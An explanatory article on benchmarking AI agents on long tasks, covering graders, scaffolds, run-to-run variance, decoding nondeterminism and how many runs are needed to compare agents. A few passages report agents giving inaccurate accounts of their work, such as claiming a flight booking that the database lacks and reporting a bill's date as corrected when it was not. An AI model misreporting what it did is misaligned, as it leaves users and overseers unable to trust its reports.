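# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks: why their runs are hard to benchmark

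## What does it take to test an agent on a long task?

An AI agent is a language model (a system that produces text by predicting what comes next) working in a loop with tools. The model issues an action, such as a command to search a folder, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Agents now repair software, answer customers, gather research and operate desktop programs. Researchers and companies measure their performance using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Some benchmarks contain long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours.

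*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from chatbots to agents rather than a sharp line between them. A system is more agentic when its environment is more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the model rather than a fixed program controls what happens next. A chatbot that can only reply is near one end, while the same model working unsupervised on a bug report with access to a terminal is much closer to the agent end.

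### Answer keys and environments

In a conventional test of a language model, the tester sends a question, the model returns one response, and a script compares the response with an answer key. The model's responses don't change later questions.

During a test, an agent's actions can change what it is working on. If it deletes the wrong file at step 12, it has to carry out step 13 without that file. Early mistakes can affect every later step, though the agent also gets chances to notice and undo them. The agent's closing message doesn't reliably show whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may report booking a flight when the database holds no reservation.

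Test designers also cannot foresee every good solution. Anthropic reports that on one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's written policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for, but the test counted the attempt as a failure.

### One repair, from instruction to grade

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) includes the complete record of an agent fixing a bug in requests, a Python library for sending web requests. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo, which is long obsolete, but testers still build tests from the same parts.

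The task began with a bug report from a user of the library. A request to a web server includes a short method name, such as GET, that specifies the action. When a program gave the library this name as raw bytes, which Python writes as b'GET', the library turned it into the literal text "b'GET'", including the b and quotation marks, and the server returned a 404 "not found" error. The agent received the report and a copy of the library's code from before the maintainers fixed the bug. Those files and the Linux terminal for working on them made up the **environment**, which is whatever the agent acts on during a test. In other tests, the environment consists of websites, databases or simulated people.

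The **scaffold**, also known as a harness, is the software between the model and the environment that supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop. Yang and colleagues' scaffold offered commands for finding files, viewing them 100 lines at a time and editing them. It discarded edits that contained syntax errors, shortened all but the five most recent results to one line each, and ended any attempt that went over $4. Such choices matter enough that testers treat the agent as the model and the scaffold together. On a set of 300 repair tasks, the same model solved 18% with this scaffold and 11% in an ordinary Linux shell.

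A **run** is one attempt by one agent at one task. The run in this example took ten tool calls. The agent searched for a file named sessions.py, got two matches, set one aside as probably a by-product of building the software, and opened the other. The viewer displayed only the first 100 of the file's 671 lines, so the agent searched the file for the function mentioned in the bug report and jumped to line 428. It added three lines there, including a comment, to convert bytes to ordinary text before the faulty call. It then created a short script, wrote code in it to send a request using a byte-string method, ran it, and got back status code 200, which means success. It deleted the script and submitted its change. The instructions had advised reproducing the bug before fixing it, but the agent ran its script only after the edit, so the success code could not show that the edit had made the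 difference.

The full ordered record of a run is its **trajectory**. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a single string:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening prompt, G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is the environment's reply, K is the number of steps, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. If the scaffold keeps the whole record in the model's context, each G_k depends on everything before it, so a small early difference can make two runs of the same task diverge.

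The **grader** decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a set of rules, another model or a person. For this repair it was a set of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. The agent never saw them. The method comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For each task, at least one test must fail on the original code and pass once the human repair is in place. Further tests, a median of 51 per task, check that older functions still work. A patch (the file listing the agent's changes) succeeds only if all the tests pass.

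The agent's patch passed, though it differed from the maintainers' fix, which replaced the faulty call with a helper function already in the library. Yang and colleagues found that the two versions behave identically, but noted that overlooking existing helpers can make code harder to maintain. Tests of behaviour don't detect this difference. They also don't distinguish between degrees of failure. In another run, on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent scrolled through one long file until its budget ran out and never submitted anything. That run scores zero, as does a patch that fails a single test.

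The commonest way to add up such verdicts is **pass@1**, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs each of N tasks m times, and cᵢ of the runs on task i succeed, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/N) × (c₁/m + c₂/m + … + c_N/m)

If an agent attempts three tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 5 and 0 times, its pass@1 is 50%, although it succeeds half the time on only one of them. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most researchers run each task only once (m = 1). Each task then contributes a single success or failure, which doesn't show how reliably the agent solves it.

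The vocabulary is not uniform across the field. Anthropic, for instance, calls a run a trial and uses "transcript" for the trajectory.

### Three meanings of "long"

A run can be long because the agent does a lot, which testers measure in steps or in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The requests repair took ten tool calls. In an older post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic described a repair that took 12 steps and said that many successful runs needed hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on repair tasks, totaling 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or roughly 426,000 tokens and 31 calls per run. These counts drive the cost of testing, but they are a weaker guide to the difficulty of the task, because an agent that searches badly can take many steps on a small job.

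Clock time is a second measure, but it depends on the speed of the company's servers and the exact agent setup, so the evaluation group METR does not report it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Readers therefore can't tell how much work an agent did from a claim that it "worked for eight hours".

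Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The resulting length is the same for every agent tested, but it depends on who was timed. METR's contractors lack the background that an employee picks up on the job, so a "two-hour task" takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

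A long task is more than a collection of short ones. Suppose an agent solves 95% of one-hour mathematics problems. Given 1,000 of them, it will get about 950 right, in any order, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the rest. A thousand mathematicians could finish the whole set in an hour, so METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR takes the same view of searching ten million words of text for a few facts, since many readers could divide the pages among themselves. Its example of a task that really takes many hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Splitting the work among people who lack that knowledge would not help much. An agent has to use what it learned early on in its later decisions, and a test made of separate short problems doesn't measure whether it can.

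### The main kinds of benchmark

Repository repair is the most studied kind of task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks like the requests bug, from 12 open-source Python projects, and three software engineers checked each one. Jimenez and colleagues found that codebases in the original SWE-bench, from which the 500 tasks come, averaged 438,000 lines, while the human repairs changed about 33 lines on average. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, but said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it because many tests rejected correct repairs and some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data.

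Simulated customer service tests use a second language model to play the customer. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), this model plays a shopper or an airline passenger while the agent under test consults a policy document and changes records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such conversations.

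*OSWorld* (2024), the standard example for computer use, has 369 tasks on real operating systems and applications. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and act by clicking and typing, as a person would. After each run, a script checks what the agent left behind, such as files, application settings or database contents.

METR's suite contains over a hundred software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, labeled with how long they take humans. METR uses an agent's results to estimate its time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks at which the agent would succeed in 50% of attempts.

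The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real paid freelance projects, which makes it the benchmark closest to the labour market. Its score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's.

### Where a measurement can fail

Suppose a developer announces that a new agent solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark. Anyone who takes this as a fact about the agent's ability is trusting the run, the sample of tasks, the grader, the setup, and the assumption that test results carry over to real work.

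An agent may score well on a single run by luck. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same test ten times without changing anything, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. The test may also include too few long tasks. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with its current suite.

Graders err both by rejecting good work and by passing incomplete work. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

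The setup is everything the tester chooses around the model, including the prompt, tools, spending limits and the machine the code runs on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a research group, reports that scores rose significantly when the group retested key models after a major upgrade to the scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026. Some choices are easy to overlook, such as whether the agent has network access. Epoch AI blocks it so that agents cannot look up the fix a human wrote. The requests agent checked its own fix by contacting a public website, and with access blocked that check would have failed even though the fix was correct.

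Whether an agent's results carry over to real work is the hardest thing to check using a benchmark alone. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid labour because they are self-contained, the instructions are complete, and a program can score the result. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing aims that no program can score, and the agents METR tested did worse on the messier tasks in its suite.

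## Why do two runs of the same agent on the same task end differently?

Two runs with the same model, instructions and files can end differently because chance affects which token the model picks, the server's arithmetic behind that choice, and how tools, websites or simulated customers respond. The agent builds each step on earlier results, so a trivial difference can lead to a different repair or a failed task.

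### Sampling the next token

To write a word, a language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. That token joins the context, and the model computes new scores for the next position. A setting called **temperature** controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

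pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Two runs will then pick the same token 52% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 shifts the probabilities to 88% and 12%, and the runs agree 79% of the time. Most choices are less evenly balanced, but runs can still diverge quickly. If two runs had a 90% chance of matching at each token, they would have about a 0.5% chance of producing the same first 50 tokens.

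The random draws come from an algorithm that repeats the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a fixed seed can reproduce a model's output only if the model, its context, the sampling settings and the numerical conditions also stay fixed. Testers who use a company's hosted model usually can't control all of these. The server may not even sample at the temperature they request. Mehta reports in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) that Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7 until the test also set a second sampling option.

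### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the output can still differ because the scores can change slightly from one run to the next.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change a total. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in, can represent 1 and roughly 1.0078 but nothing in between. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and the total is still 1 after it adds 0.0027.

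These numbers come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also gives an example of two nearly tied tokens. In one answer to a question, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two texts diverged at that word.

The order of addition depends partly on other people's requests. Servers process requests in batches, and the low-level routines that run on the chip, known as kernels, divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting discrepancies pass from layer to layer and from token to token until they change the output. Yuan and colleagues had instead attributed the discrepancies to the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel threads finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company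 Thinking Machines, disputes that explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results. The post attributes the variation to changes in server traffic, which change the batch size.

To support its argument, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the switch lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

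Hardware also adds variation. Yuan and colleagues ran small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In BF16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems, but only about 1 point on a set of 500. More than 90% of its answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point, so most of these divergences had little effect on the score. With the 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2% diverged, but the model needs twice the memory and time. Batch-independent kernels add less overhead, though *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that their results still depend on the type of chip. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still described reproducible greedy decoding as a common but false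 assumption.

Setting the temperature to 0 can make an agent's runs consistent enough on short tasks. Mehta gave four models 20 questions that took around five steps each and ran every question five times. At temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and the older Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3.

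### Tools, timing and simulated users

Even a perfectly repeatable model would behave differently if it received different input. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a service from timing out. The software that assembles the model's context can also retrieve different documents or memories from one run to the next.

Testers remove much of this variation by giving every run a fresh copy of the same files, but some tasks depend on things outside the copy. The requests repair, for example, used a public website, and an outage there would have made a correct fix look broken. A command that normally finishes just within its time limit can also fail on a busy machine. In customer service tests such as τ-bench, the model playing the customer also samples its tokens, so it may give an order number in its opening message in one run and wait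 for the agent to ask in another.

Repeated runs of the same model may also use different hardware and software if different providers serve it. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), for example, used MiniMax M2.5 through a service with 16 possible providers.

### How one token changes the rest of a run

Hydari and Iqbal write the agent's loop as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1}

S_r is the state at round r, which consists of the goal, the conversation, the agent's memory and tools, and the condition of the environment. Y_r is the text the model generates, A_r is the action the scaffold reads out of that text, and O_r is the result. All of these feed into the next state.

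Two runs can differ in wording without differing in action. If the agent writes "let me look for the file" in one run and "I'll find the file" in the other, but issues the same search command in both, it gets the same result, and the environment is the same in both runs. The contexts still differ by a few words, which slightly changes the scores the model gives every later token.

If the commands differ, the agents see different output. One may find the faulty function at once while the other reads an unrelated file and forms a wrong theory about the bug. Searches leave the files unchanged, but once the agents make different edits, even identical commands can return different results because each agent is working with the files it has changed.

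### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues collected their 60,000 runs on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the value the model's developers recommend. Each of these twelve configurations attempted every task ten times.

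Half of the configurations appear below. Across all twelve, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, as noted earlier.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8%, 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2%, 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4%, 26.4% |
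| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8%, 25.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8%, 65.0% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 60.6%, 66.6% |

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation of scores for any combination of model and scaffold, and increased it for several. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore measure a weaker agent without getting a steadier score. A two-point difference between two single runs may be due entirely to chance.

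Total scores hide much of the variation between runs, because newly solved tasks offset newly failed ones. In *ReFold* (2026), a paper on managing agents' context, one configuration solved 37 of 50 tasks in one run and 39 in the next. It solved three tasks only in the first run and five only in the second, so eight outcomes changed even though the total rose by just two.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. The median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B.

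This measure counts any change of wording, so early divergence doesn't show that the agents had already chosen different approaches. Comparing their actions is a better way to tell. Mehta found that Llama 3.1 70B's runs had taken different actions by the second step on about half of 200 research questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that 60% of first differences in action came within two steps, and that ambiguous instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

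Bjarnason and colleagues trace a failed task back to the word where two runs diverged. The task was to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code."

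In the run where the agent wrote "search", it guessed the file's location and searched only inside that file. In the run where it wrote "check", it searched the whole directory. It found the right file both times. After the narrow search, however, it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and its patch failed. In the other run, it examined the code more carefully, found the correct place and passed.

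In this case, a tiny difference came before opposite outcomes, but that doesn't prove that the choice of word caused the failure. The narrow search did find the right file, and hundreds of later tokens could also have varied. To test the explanation, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

### Early choices in business software

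In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observed larger differences between runs on office work. In their 106 tasks, an agent uses business applications through a web browser, for example to approve an expense claim in one program and record the payment in another. Most tasks take more than 100 steps. The grader awards points for each part of the final result, so a near miss scores higher than a run that achieved nothing.

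Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one staff grievance task three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. In its best run it completed the personnel records, the expenses and the follow-up tasks, and failed only at setting up an event in a ticketing program. On an expense claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 out of 1, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such differences are. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt.

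Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to "bifurcation points", where a small difference commits the agent to one path. An agent may have to decide which application to open first, how to read an unclear form, or whether to retry a failed operation. If it spends 50 steps struggling with an unfamiliar control, it may run out of steps before finishing. The researchers rule out the environment as a cause because they reset it before every run, but a reset only ensures the same starting state, and pages may still load at different speeds.

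In another of their tasks, an early mistake spoiled later work. Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company customer named Arcturus Digital in an accounting program. It also entered the name of a contact, Elena Vasquez, and the program created an individual customer under her name. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and other entries to the wrong customer. Fifty-two steps later it opened a balance report, saw "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" beside the expected $55,000, and concluded that the accounts were correct. The agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake, although creating the customer was worth only one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also created the wrong customer, so this was probably a shared weakness rather than bad luck in one run.

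### Do longer runs vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that longer trajectories amplify variance. They inferred this from how early runs diverge and did not vary the length of the tasks. Most pairs of runs diverge within a few dozen tokens, so the effect of length depends on what happens after that point.

Variance need not keep rising as tasks get longer. If a run succeeds with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks when p is 50%. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each step. It finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task 50% of the time and a 300-step task 5% of the time. Its results are least predictable on the 69-step task and become more predictable on the 300-step task because it nearly always fails.

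Khanal and colleagues varied task length, using 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. For each of ten models, they divided the variance of success on the longer half of the tasks by the variance on the shorter half. The ratio was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models and 0.26 for the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. Most of this follows from the formula for the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, which by itself would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the measured 2.60. Llama's rate fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, which would multiply the variance by about 0.3. The researchers calculated variance across tasks, so their ratio mixes differences between tasks with differences between repeated runs.

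Mehta's results are mixed as well. The research questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions (correlation 0.51). The difficulty of a question may cause both, and a longer sequence has more places to differ. On 50 SWE-bench tasks, however, the models with the longest runs were not the least consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and had the most stable step counts, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 28 and had the least stable.

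Bjarnason and colleagues also used only scaffolds that keep the whole record in context. Many scaffolds for long tasks summarise or drop old material when space runs short. A summary might erase a trivial difference in wording, or it might lose a crucial fact in one run and keep it in another. *ReFold* provides a little evidence from seven configurations, some of which compress their context, each run twice at temperature 0. In six of them, the two scores differed by one to three tasks out of 50. In the seventh, which ran closest to its context limit, the score rose from 17 to 25. Two runs are too few to tell whether the shortage of space caused this larger difference.

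### How diverged runs can reach the same result

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can reach the same result by different routes. Suppose that at each step an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. The probability that an agent which started well is on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

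If e is 1% and r is 0, the chance of being on the right track falls to 5% after 300 steps, as in the earlier example. If r is 10%, it settles at about 91% however long the run continues. An early mistake also stops mattering. After 50 steps, an agent that started on the wrong track is only 0.3 percentage points less likely to be on the right one than an agent that started there. Real agents recover less reliably, since they can't undo every action and don't notice every error.

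Feedback from the environment raises r. The failed Paginator patch contained a syntax error, which running the file would have exposed. SWE-agent's scaffold would have rejected the edit and let the agent try again.

In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve scientific machine-learning models in four separate long runs on each of six benchmarks. The gains were similar from run to run where progress came from ordinary engineering. On one benchmark, a large gain depended on finding a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective, and the agent found it in only two of the four runs. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent can test each engineering change and keep what works, but gets no error message when it misses an idea.

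Two runs can end differently because only one of them finishes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four scientific tasks and found that 42% of configuration-task pairs finished in some runs but not in others, with the share ranging from 18% to 72% depending on the task. Runs can also reach the same wrong result. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where its runs followed almost the same steps to a wrong answer.

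An agent can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. In the SaaS-Bench expense task, Claude Opus 4.6 created a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March. It spotted the error at step 124 and opened the bill to correct it, but never checked whether the change had taken effect. At step 210 it reported that the bill was dated 20 March, although the accounting program still had it as 19 March.

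## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

Detecting a true difference of two percentage points between two agents on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36 runs of each. These figures, from Bjarnason and colleagues, depend on how much scores vary between runs. They also apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and no number of repeat runs can fully show which agent would do better on other tasks.

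Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, shows how a single run can mislead. On five coding tasks scored from 0 to 1, one configuration led another by 0.054 after one run, and its 0.300 lead on one task accounted for the whole difference. When Jarmak ran both configurations three times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The gap on that one task disappeared, because it had come from one unusually bad attempt by the other configuration.

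### These tasks or new ones

A tester may want to know whether agent A beats agent B on the benchmark's own tasks, or whether A would also win on new tasks of the same kind. If only the benchmark's tasks matter, chance affects the result through variation between runs, which gradually averages out as the runs are repeated. A prediction about new tasks is less certain because a different set of 500 tasks might have suited B better.

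*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two cases in which only the tasks at hand matter: a driving test with public questions and a set of important open problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability, so the choice of tasks also adds uncertainty.

To calculate that uncertainty, statisticians treat the benchmark as a random sample from a large pool of possible tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this approach for language models, using methods already standard in other sciences. Agent benchmarks fit the assumption loosely. SWE-bench Verified is not a random sample of all software repair tasks, so the calculation applies to further tasks collected in the same way from similar projects, and is little guide to results in other programming languages or on private code.

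### Splitting the variance

Suppose an agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these rates over all tasks. Repeated attempts at task i then have the usual pass-or-fail variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Its average over all tasks is the within-task variance:

V_run = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p − average of pᵢ²

Success rates also differ from task to task, and their variance is

V_task = average of pᵢ² − p²

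Adding the two cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves

V_task + V_run = p − p² = p(1 − p)

For an agent with success rates of 100%, 50% and 0% on three tasks, the average success rate p is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Differences between the tasks contribute 0.167 of this, and inconsistency on the second task contributes 0.083.

If a tester runs each of N tasks m times, averaging divides V_run by m. It doesn't change V_task, because more attempts at the same tasks reveal nothing about how hard other tasks would be. The **standard error**, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is therefore

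√(V_run / (N × m)) for the same tasks

√((V_task + V_run / m) / N) for new tasks

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

### An example with 500 tasks

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4% over Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs at temperature 1.0, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. The variance of a whole run's score is V_run/500, so V_run is 500 × 0.015², or 0.113. About half of the total variance therefore comes from inconsistency within tasks and the other half from differences between tasks.

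| Runs per task | Standard error, same 500 tasks | Standard error, 500 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.5 |

Doing ten runs instead of one cuts the error by two thirds for the same tasks, but by only a quarter for new tasks. More than ten runs barely help with new tasks, where the error cannot fall below about 1.5 points unless the tester adds tasks.

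The half-and-half split is a rough estimate, since ten scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The true standard deviation could be as low as 1.0 point, which would put only a quarter of the variance within tasks. Wang recommends calculating V_run from the results on each task instead of from the total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on per-task results.

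Lowering the temperature can make an agent more consistent, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Miller considers a model whose success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V_task is 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. If the model always gives its more likely answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. V_run falls to zero but V_task rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and more runs can no longer reduce any of it.

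### The sample-size formula

Suppose a tester runs two agents n times each on the same tasks, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% significance level, the tester calls a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the agents are equally good.

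The **power** of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. For 80% power, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so that bad luck hides it only 20% of the time:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

n ≈ 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ²/δ²

α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and the two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 above. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, n = 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs. Halving the difference to 1 quadruples the number of runs, to 36.

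Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to tell two agents apart at the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations they observed. The table gives the number of runs per agent at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
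| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the stricter 1% level, the nine runs needed rise to 14, and the 36 rise to 53. The smallest numbers in the table apply only if the tester already knows σ, which cannot be estimated from a single run. Jarmak cites advice from reinforcement learning research to estimate σ from at least 20 pilot runs.

The formula also shows how misleading single runs can be. If σ is 1.5 and agent A is truly two points better, one run of each puts B ahead 17% of the time. If A is only one point better, this rises to 32%. An observed lead would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour would exaggerate its one-point advantage at least fourfold.

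Comparing more agents makes a false result more likely. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, includes corrections for this.

A team choosing an agent for one of its own jobs may need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came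 out ahead 28–44% of the time.

By the same formula, detecting the effect of switching to a larger model would take about 21 runs on each model. Detecting the widest gap between agents on the same model would take 39 runs of each agent on the larger model and 113 on the smaller. The researchers picked these gaps after seeing the results, so the counts are probably too low. With only one task, luck on an attempt also affects the score in full, because there are no other tasks to average over.

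### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare their results on each task as well as their totals. Suppose that in one run each, A solves 182 of 500 tasks (36.4%) and B solves 172 (34.4%). Both solve 116, A alone solves 66, and B alone solves 56. If the agents had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the two-point difference would be 3.0 points. Comparing task by task reduces it to 2.2 points, because tasks that both agents solve or both fail no longer add noise.

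Chance alone could still easily produce this lead. If a coin toss decided each of the 122 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 66 to 56 would occur about 40% of the time. Even two runs of the same agent would disagree on roughly 112 of the 500 tasks if V_run were 0.113, as it was for DeepSWE-preview.

Miller's general rule is that the variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both agents, so comparing the agents task by task, which statisticians call pairing, removes the variation due to shared difficulty. Pairing can't remove the variation between runs, because one agent's luck on an attempt is independent of the other's. If the tester cares only about the benchmark's own tasks, the sample-size formula above already accounts for the shared difficulty.

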